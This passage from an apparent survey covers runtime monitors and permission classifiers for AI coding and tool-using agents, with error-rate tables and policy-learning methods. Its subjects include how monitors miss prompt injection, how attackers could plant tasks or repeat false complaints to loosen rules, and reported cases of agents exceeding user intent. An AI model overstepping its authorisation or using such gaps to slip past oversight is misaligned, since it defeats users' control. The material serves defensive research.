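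Another of Ray's experiments uses 123 pairs of cases in which the proposed action and the instruction behind it are identical, word for word. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other, unauthorised case it came from text that a tool returned. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. When three models could also read where the instruction came from, only the largest used that fact reliably. This model, with 7 billion parameters, ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a model with half a billion parameters gave equal scores every time. All three models are small by current standards.

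### Why logs of unguarded runs cannot settle the frontier

The Neyman–Pearson argument assumes that the monitor's decisions do not affect which actions the agent proposes. In practice, a blocked agent tries something else. Ray put judges inside AgentDojo's agent loop and reran 949 attacks under each condition, using a small 7-billion-parameter model as the agent.

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
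|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% | 0% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 of 949 | 18.0% | 78% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 30 of 949 | 24.3% | 12% |

The large drop from 45 to 4 came with a large number of blocked calls. In the office tasks, which made up 560 of the runs, no attack succeeded even without a monitor. The 3-billion-parameter judge still blocked 85 per cent of the calls there and reduced task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. These judges were also small, so the experiment does not show how much a current frontier model would have to block.

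Blocking also caused some attacks to succeed. In a separate rerun of 389 matched cases, the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when it was present. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22.

Ray proves that recordings made without a monitor can't reveal this effect. For example, two agents, A and B, might each propose a payment that has a 10 per cent chance of being a theft. The monitor can't tell which proposals are thefts. If the first payment goes through, the next proposal is always harmless. If the monitor blocks it, A's next proposal is still harmless, but B's is another theft half the time. A monitor that must never miss a theft has to block the first payment from either agent, and B's second payment as well. On average it blocks 0.9 harmless payments for A and 1.4 for B. But without a monitor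 the two agents behave identically, so no analysis of those recordings could distinguish them.

The monitor's past decisions can be useful information for the same reason. Ray gives a two-step example in which a blocked agent tries again, and the second proposal looks the same to the judge regardless of the first. The second proposal is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the first looked risky, and 2 per cent of the time if it didn't. To hold the chance of harm at 5 per cent, a monitor that keeps the first score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average, while one that discards it blocks 0.86.

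### Automatic and human approval in coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents have published error rates for the judges they use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a language model acting as judge) replaces the user's approval for shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same input using step-by-step reasoning.

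| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage trades misses for false blocks without any new information about the action. The false-block rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only cases that employees noticed or later reviews found, and dangerous actions that nobody noticed might also be harder for the classifier to catch.

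In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's own commentary and the tools' results, it did worse on the test of overreaching actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Without tool results, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because tool results can contain untrusted text that misleads the classifier.

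OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The reviewer agreed with 99.1 per cent of users' approvals of requests to leave the sandbox, which implies a false-block rate of about 0.9 per cent if the users were always right. It missed 9.7 per cent of invented cases of overreach and 0.7 per cent of invented prompt-injection attacks. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different test cases and Codex's sandbox filters out most actions before review.

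Users are not always right, however. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts may concern safe commands. The same post describes a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without being told what the study measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

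The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison covers only misses. Still, the comparison suggests that many people who approve every prompt are close to the "permit everything" end of the frontier, even though they know better than any classifier what they meant to ask for.

Anthropic later reduced auto mode's misses mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings. For instance, the classifier is now told whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code to it. On a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for this change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better information and how much from stricter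 blocking.

### When the request leaves its limits unsaid

Error rates are much higher when users do not say exactly what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without saying whose. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. The miss rate was 81 per cent when they included the file edits that auto mode permits without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent to the different kind of work. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions may pass when the user's intent is ambiguous.

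Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 requests to find out what information the judges lacked. The judges in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54 and 93 per cent of unauthorised actions. But of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, the benchmark's answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, even though the user had never stated that limit.

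Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. Replacing the judge with a more capable model raised misses from 77 to 82 out of 84 in Codex, and from 25 to 26 out of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests in the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

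Yang and colleagues then varied what the judges could read, using nine models and the same recorded actions throughout. They added three things: a sentence stating the user's limits, the earlier tool results, and the current attributes of each target, such as its owner.

| What the judge read | Misses without the limits | Misses with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
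| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current attributes | 59% | 1% |

Knowing who owns a file does little to help a judge spot an unauthorised deletion if the judge does not know that ownership matters. Knowing the limits can also be of little help if the judge cannot see who owns what. For example, when an agent cancels a job by its number, the command does not show the job's owner. Judges that knew the limits missed 60 per cent of unauthorised cancellations of this kind without tool results, but only 4 per cent with them. Two facts that are nearly useless separately can therefore be decisive together, so it is risky to judge an observation by testing it alone.

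Stating the limits also reduced false blocks, from 25 to 9 per cent with the request and tool calls alone, so the judges had not simply become stricter. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete and correct, whereas real users would have to think of the limits themselves.

Codex's judge still made some errors when it had the relevant information, because of how it weighed that information. With the limits stated, it rated 30 of the unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

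### Finding out what a command does

The text of a command can leave out the fact that determines whether it is safe. `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and recompiles a program. But a file called the Makefile determines what it deletes, and in a different project the same command could delete all the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and gave each a "safe twin" with the same request and command, except that the command runs harmless code.

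Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container whose state it has saved, with the network off. It records what the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model receives a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the saved state. Like Tether, the shell monitor described earlier, Caper observes what a command does before the changes become permanent.

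| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the approver more of the dialogue reduced harm but led it to block more harmless commands. Observing the effects reduced both. When making predictions, the model could read the files that the command used, so it often had the relevant code. It still blocked as many safe twins, because a prediction left it unsure. The last two rows are another case in which a judge did worse with more information, since the full dialogue increased both kinds of error.

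The tasks suit this method especially well because the harm is always a deleted or overwritten file, which the approver can read about directly. Wu and colleagues point out that Caper can't undo effects outside the container, and that a malicious program could detect the test run and cause harm only afterward.

### The data that richer context needs

The frontier in the payment example relies on the counts being the true rates. Someone who had only a sample of payments would have to estimate those rates, and each added fact leaves fewer cases in every cell. The cell of large payments to known payees contains 45 appropriate payments and no thefts. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on its theft rate is 6.4 per cent, which is higher than the 5 per cent rate among all thousand payments, so the sample cannot show that this cell is safer than average.

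Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, have to account for this limitation explicitly. They describe an agent's situation by a few yes/no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected folder. They use logs to estimate what each type of action leads to in each situation, then calculate an upper limit on the chance that any agent restricted to certain actions will cause irreversible harm during a task.

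Every pair of a situation and an action needs its own quota of logged cases, fixed before anyone looks at the data. With $n$ cases for a pair, $k$ possible outcomes, $R$ pairs in total and a chance $\delta$ that any estimate is further off than allowed, the margin of error is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k - 2)\,R}{\delta}}.$$

$\beta$ is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of all the outcomes. Suppose there are 100 pairs with two possible outcomes each, and the designer wants to estimate every probability to within 10 percentage points ($\beta = 0.2$) with 95 per cent confidence. Each pair needs 415 cases, so the designer needs 41,500 in total. One more yes/no fact can double the number of pairs, which raises the total to about 90,000. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many cases.

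Logs rarely cover all pairs evenly, so the total needed is usually higher. If a pair falls short of its quota, the method assumes the action's worst possible outcome, and the agent may lose a harmless action. Leaving out facts to reduce the data needed is also risky, because the guarantee assumes that the remaining facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei note that restricting the agent to stopping and handing over to a person always meets the safety target, however little data there is.

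## Policies written or revised while the agent runs

The facts that a fixed policy lacks often become available while the agent runs, through a new request, a page returned by a tool, a user's complaint about a wrong decision, or a robot's camera image of a closed door. Several systems therefore write or change their rules after work has begun. They have more information by then, but a person or a model still has to turn it into rules.

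### A policy for each request

A policy written for each request can use that request to distinguish the refund to Maya from the same payment made during an inbox summary. Tiffany and colleagues also handle requests that refer to a text nobody has read yet.

Their example is "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". Only the first action is predictable, which is to fetch the page. Any tool might be appropriate after that, so a policy completed at this point would have to permit all of them. Sapien leaves a hole in the policy instead:

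```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

Once the page has arrived, the agent must call a special action that fills the hole. Sapien then runs `gen_todo`, a short function that puts the page's text into a new instruction ("Do these tasks: ..."). The policy generator, a language model, writes rules for this instruction, and Sapien inserts them where the hole was. Suppose the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`. The new rules permit one forwarded message and one new email, in either order, both with fixed recipients. They don't permit a payment, although the list could have included one.

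Filling a hole from a web page exposes the policy generator to text that an attacker may have planted. Sapien otherwise keeps such text away from the generator. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has made the page part of the request. Anyone who can edit the page can add a malicious task without hijacking the model.

This is convincing for a private list, but less so for a page that also contains text the user never meant to delegate, such as visitors' comments. The generator would have to distinguish the tasks from the comments, and Tiffany and colleagues do not assume that it can resist planted instructions.

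The generator also makes ordinary mistakes, both blocking actions it should allow and allowing actions it should block. Many of the false blocks happen because the generator hasn't seen the data. In one task, the request mentions the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database calls it "London Luxury", so a rule that compares the two names stops a correct booking. In another, the user wants to change a "standing order" for the rent, but the bank's records store it as a one-time payment, so a judge that takes the request too literally rejects the update. Sometimes the generator leaves out a tool that the agent needs for reading, or doesn't foresee that the agent will need to work around a broken tool.

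In one of its misses, a rule for editing a scheduled payment specified which payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. In another, a rule contained a misspelled parameter name, so the real parameter went unchecked. Tiffany and colleagues note that comparing policies with the tools' documentation would catch the misspelling.

Vague requests cause misses that no amount of checking would catch, because only the user knows what they meant. "Handle my inbox" authorises almost anything, so the policy permits almost anything. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker who chose the name. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting such requests and asking the user before writing the policy. Users may answer "Which Bob?" more carefully than the approval prompts discussed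 earlier, because they can't answer it by clicking "yes" out of habit.

Policies fail for some tools even when the request is clear. A call to `send_money` shows the payee and the amount, but a call to `run_python` contains a whole program, and checking the call's arguments isn't enough to determine what the program will do.

Writing policies also takes time. On the long tasks of the Toolathlon benchmark, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds per task writing the policy with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Across the models and both benchmarks, filling a deferred hole added another 74 to 196 seconds to the tasks that had one.

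### Learning rules from labelled runs

Sapien discards its policy when the task ends, so the generator can repeat the same mistake in later tasks. Other systems keep one set of rules and correct it as people label the agent's behaviour. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert rules written in AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, and recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules can refer to 16 to 24 yes/no facts about an action, such as whether it deletes files. AutoSpec improves the rules with a loop much like the refinement loop for programs.

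1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs and collect the mistakes.
2. Search for the smallest combination of facts that holds in the missed unsafe runs but not in the safe runs that the rules flagged.
3. Use these facts to build changes to the rules: an extra condition, an exception, a dropped condition or a new rule.
4. Keep the best change if it improves the score. Otherwise stop.

AutoSpec's running example begins with one rule, which flags every network call. The rule wrongly flags nine harmless scripts that fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It also misses a script that steals credentials, because the script reaches the network through a separate process that the "network call" check does not detect. AutoSpec therefore adds a second rule for actions that read credentials and contact an outside host.

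AutoSpec never adds new facts, so the cells stay the same. The labels help whoever maintains the rules decide which cells to forbid, but the monitor still checks the same facts. Revising the rules can help a great deal if the original choice of cells was poor.

Ma and colleagues tested code-writing agents and simulated household robots. They describe the expert's code rules as over-approximating the set of unsafe runs and the household rules as under-approximating it. The code rules caught nearly all the unsafe runs but raised many false alarms. The household rules raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the unsafe runs.

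| Agents | Expert rules: unsafe runs caught | Expert rules: alarms that were correct | Revised rules: unsafe runs caught | Revised rules: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.4% | 54.4% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Household | 32.7% | 100% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

The figures for the revised rules come from a test in which AutoSpec learned from a random 70 per cent of the runs and was tested on the other 30 per cent. The expert's figures come from a different comparison, so small differences between the columns mean little.

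Ma and colleagues report even better results for AutoSpec in that other comparison, but the counts implied by those results are puzzling. For code, the results imply 38 unsafe test runs for the expert's rules and 48 for AutoSpec's. For household robots, they imply 52 unsafe test runs, which is every unsafe run in the dataset and would have left none to learn from.

### Local exceptions and thin evidence

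Sometimes the missing fact is an unwritten local custom. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses complaints from users to learn such customs. A small language model decides whether to allow or refuse each action. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three general rules in plain English. One rule is that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. The small model receives the relevant rules with each new case.

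A general rule can cover a mixed cell, which Kim and colleagues call a "mixed-label region". To find these regions, LiSA groups similar past cases and picks out the groups that contain both verdicts. It then writes narrower rules from the details that differ. In one group, a friend has attended a public lecture, and the right decision depends on whether it was an ordinary talk or a fringe event. The small model could already read this detail, and the complaints show that it matters.

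Kim and colleagues also work out how much splitting a cell could achieve. Suppose a cell $z$ contains a share $\Pr(z)$ of all cases, and a proportion $\eta$ of the cases in it call for refusal. A single decision for the whole cell is wrong about the minority at best, so splitting the cell can reduce the overall error rate by at most

$$\Pr(z)\,\min\{\eta,\,1-\eta\}.$$

In the example of the thousand payments, the cell of large payments contains 50 appropriate payments and 30 thefts, so splitting it could remove up to 30 errors. The cell of small payments contains 900 appropriate payments and 20 thefts, so splitting it could remove up to 20. By this measure, the cell of large payments should be split first.

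But the measure treats a theft and a false block as equally bad. If a theft is ten times as bad, the best single decision for the large payments is to block them all, which does as much harm as 50 false blocks. The best single decision for the small payments is to permit them all, which does as much harm as 200 false blocks. The small payments then offer more to gain than the large ones. This reversal happens whenever a theft is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false block.

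A rule that has been right once has a perfect record but little evidence behind it. LiSA therefore estimates a cautious lower bound on each general rule's reliability, using the number of cases that support it, $s$, and the number that contradict it, $c$. The bound is the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution, and LiSA uses the rule only if the bound is at least 0.55. For a rule with no contradictions, the bound is

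$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

This gives 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. The narrow rules are exempt because they exist to show the small model that similar cases have had different verdicts.

Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of the right cases that a method picks out with the share of its picks that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

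| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model without learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the evidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The narrow rules matter most when the reports are correct. Without them, LiSA's score falls from 0.962 to 0.931. The evidence threshold makes a large difference when some reports are wrong, but hardly any when they are all correct.

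The simulation was easier than real use because LiSA received a report of every mistake it made, including each action it should have refused. Real users notice when the system blocks their work but may never find out that it leaked something. If most complaints are about false blocks, the rules could slowly become too permissive. The wrong reports in the simulation were also random, but an attacker with an account could submit the same false complaint many times and get a rule past the threshold.

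### Cases unlike the ones seen

AutoSpec's test on unseen runs is fairly easy, because a random split of one dataset puts similar runs on both sides. The safe code runs also came from a language model that Ma and colleagues had prompted to avoid triggering the security facts, which makes them easier to tell from the unsafe ones. AutoSpec treats a run as safe unless some rule flags it, so it is likely to miss new kinds of danger that the dataset doesn't contain.

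Ma and colleagues suggest that the mistakes left when the loop stops show where the rules need a new fact. But mistakes may also remain because the search keeps only changes that help immediately, so it can get stuck before finding the best rules. A mixed cell, meaning two runs with the same recorded facts but different labels, would be a more direct sign that a new fact is needed.

LiSA uses only the original small model when no rule seems relevant, so the error rate on unfamiliar cases should stay roughly the same unless the system wrongly matches them to familiar ones. This can happen because it finds rules by similarity of meaning, and a new case can resemble an old one in everything except the detail that determines the correct decision. Kim and colleagues kept all variants of a scenario on the same side of their split, which makes their test harder than AutoSpec's, but the test cases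 still came from the same benchmarks.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes each proposed action with a fixed set of records, such as where an argument came from and whether an approval is still pending. A language model proposes changes when the rules prove too strict for harmless tasks or too loose to stop attacks. A solver then searches all possible combinations of record values, including those that no recorded run contains, for one that the rules would permit but a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the rules need another revision. Otherwise, an administrator reviews the rules, and they stay frozen while the agent runs.

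The solver covers every combination of records, but it can't determine whether the records are right. A language model fills in some of them, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model wrongly records an attacker's account number as the user's own, the policy can work exactly as proved and still permit the theft.

### Checks at different stages

Some facts do not yet exist when a policy is written. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base an argument on this in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, using the example of a care robot. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

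Before the robot moves, the first layer compares its plan with the instruction and the house rules, and would reject a plan that left out the water. The second layer uses sensor data to find that Room 15 is off limits because of a clinical procedure, so it removes that visit from the plan. The third layer monitors the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single layer can certify intent, the state of the world and physical feasibility together. Their central step is a mixed-cell argument. Suppose two runs have the same instruction and plan, but Room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. Only one run is safe, but they look identical until the sensors report. A check made before then can assume the room is open and risk missing the unsafe run, or assume it is closed and block safe visits. The same reasoning applies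 to a collision that depends on how the movement unfolds.

Their formal result is narrower than this conclusion. The result is that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either break one of their timing requirements or rebuild the three stages inside a single component. A single monitor could therefore run the whole time and read each fact as it arrives. Sapien's monitor already does this for two kinds of fact, since it holds a policy derived from the request and checks each payment against the history available by then.

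Bensalem and colleagues object that hidden stages are harder to audit and that nobody could estimate their failure rates separately. That is a good reason to separate the stages when certifying a robot, but it doesn't show that a combined monitor would make more mistakes. The argument does rule out a policy that settles all three questions before the information arrives.

Their first timing requirement also fits some agents badly. Under it, a check of the user's intent must finish before the system observes anything about the world, because physical actions are often irreversible. But the assistant can't know that the user wants Maya to receive 40 dollars until it has read the payment history. For such tasks, a workable version would require the check to finish before each irreversible action.

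If the three layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

even if their failures are related. Three layers that each succeed 99 per cent of the time give at least 97 per cent. This formula takes no account of false blocks, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could earn a perfect safety score by blocking everything. False blocks also accumulate, since a plan needs the approval of all three layers. If each layer wrongly stops 5 per cent of safe plans, together they stop between 5 and 15 per cent.

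### Postponing the verdict

A monitor can also decline to decide when it lacks a fact. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to agents that change their own plans. The user or a trusted service first approves a structured contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use and the duties it must fulfil. Whenever the agent adds or replaces a subgoal, the monitor checks the new plan against the contract before the subgoal takes effect, and it checks again before each action.

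In their example, an agent is investigating a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the program, but it must record a review before directing customer traffic to that version. A list of allowed actions permits both steps even without the review. If the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review, the monitor rejects the new goal before any customer reaches the unreviewed version.

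The monitor can return four verdicts.

| Verdict | Reason | Can the agent proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every way the plan could continue is within the contract | Yes |
| Deny | The monitor has found a definite violation | No |
| Indeterminate | The monitor cannot settle the question | No |
| Reauthorize | The policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check | Not until a new check succeeds |

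"Reauthorize" separates two situations that a one-time approval treats alike, because the same plan may have been safe yesterday and be unsafe today.

"Indeterminate" is the "unknown" of the three-valued models, and Zhu and Wang prove how it can change. Let $T$ be the set of ways in which the plan could really continue. The monitor may work with a simpler description that over-approximates $T$. Let $A_1$ be a coarse description and $A_2$ a tighter one, so that

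$$T \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1.$$

If everything in $A_1$ is safe, so is everything in $A_2$, and a proof of safety still holds after the refinement. If $A_1$ contains an unsafe sequence, the verdict is "Indeterminate", because that sequence may not be in $T$. Moving to $A_2$ may remove the sequence and change the verdict to "Allow". It cannot by itself justify "Deny", because a denial requires an unsafe sequence that the plan could really follow, and one that remains in $A_2$ may still not be in $T$.

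In the release example, a coarse description might record only that the plan contains a selection, a review and a change of traffic. That description also fits a plan that moves the traffic before the review, so the monitor can't approve the plan. A description that keeps the order shows that the review comes first, so the monitor can allow the plan.

"Indeterminate" and "Deny" both stop the agent, but they call for different responses. A definite violation means that the plan must change, while an undecided case may need only a finer description or a missing observation. Until someone supplies it, a safe plan remains falsely blocked. Zhu and Wang expect coarser descriptions to produce more undecided cases rather than more unsafe approvals, so the added errors would be false blocks. Passing undecided cases to a person brings back the problems of human approval.

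Their software lists every possible sequence instead of refining descriptions automatically, and it returns "Indeterminate" when there are more than 4,096. If the steps of different subgoals can be interleaved freely, two subgoals of four steps each allow 70 sequences, and three allow 34,650. The monitor may therefore be unable to approve a safe plan of only twelve actions.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of workflows, each with a harmless version and one in which the agent drifts from the approved task. The monitor let all 48 harmless versions finish. It denied 43 of the drifting versions, asked for reauthorisation in the other 5, and never allowed a forbidden state. A plain list of allowed actions let 33 of the 48 drifting versions reach a forbidden state.

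This result shows that the program enforces its contracts correctly. Zhu and Wang wrote the workflows themselves and used the same formal model to determine the right answers, so the test provides little evidence about whether a contract would match what a real user wanted. It also provides little evidence about how much trouble undecided cases would cause, because none of the 96 workflows ended with an undecided verdict.

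### What the policy's author knew

Every policy in these systems is again an abstraction. Let $k$ be everything a policy's author knew when writing it, and let $o$ be what the monitor observes when the agent proposes an action. Situations that agree on both $k$ and $o$ fall in the same cell, and that cell may still be mixed.

Writing the policy later adds to $k$. In the to-do list example, $k$ grows from the request alone to the request and the page. In the "reply to Bob" example, adding the whole inbox would not help identify the right Bob if both Bobs had written about plausible business. Labelled cases also add information to $k$, but only about situations similar to the labelled ones.

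Waiting for more information also gives attackers more chances to influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues contrast their system, Sapien, with the earlier Progent, which feeds tool results to a language model after every call so that the model can rewrite the rules if necessary. Progent can therefore adapt to anything the agent learns, including from an attacker's email. Sapien lets tool results change the rules only where the user has delegated the task to a text, and otherwise treats them as data for rules already in place. A forged entry in the payment history could still mislead the check on a refund, but it couldn't add permission to delete the user's files.
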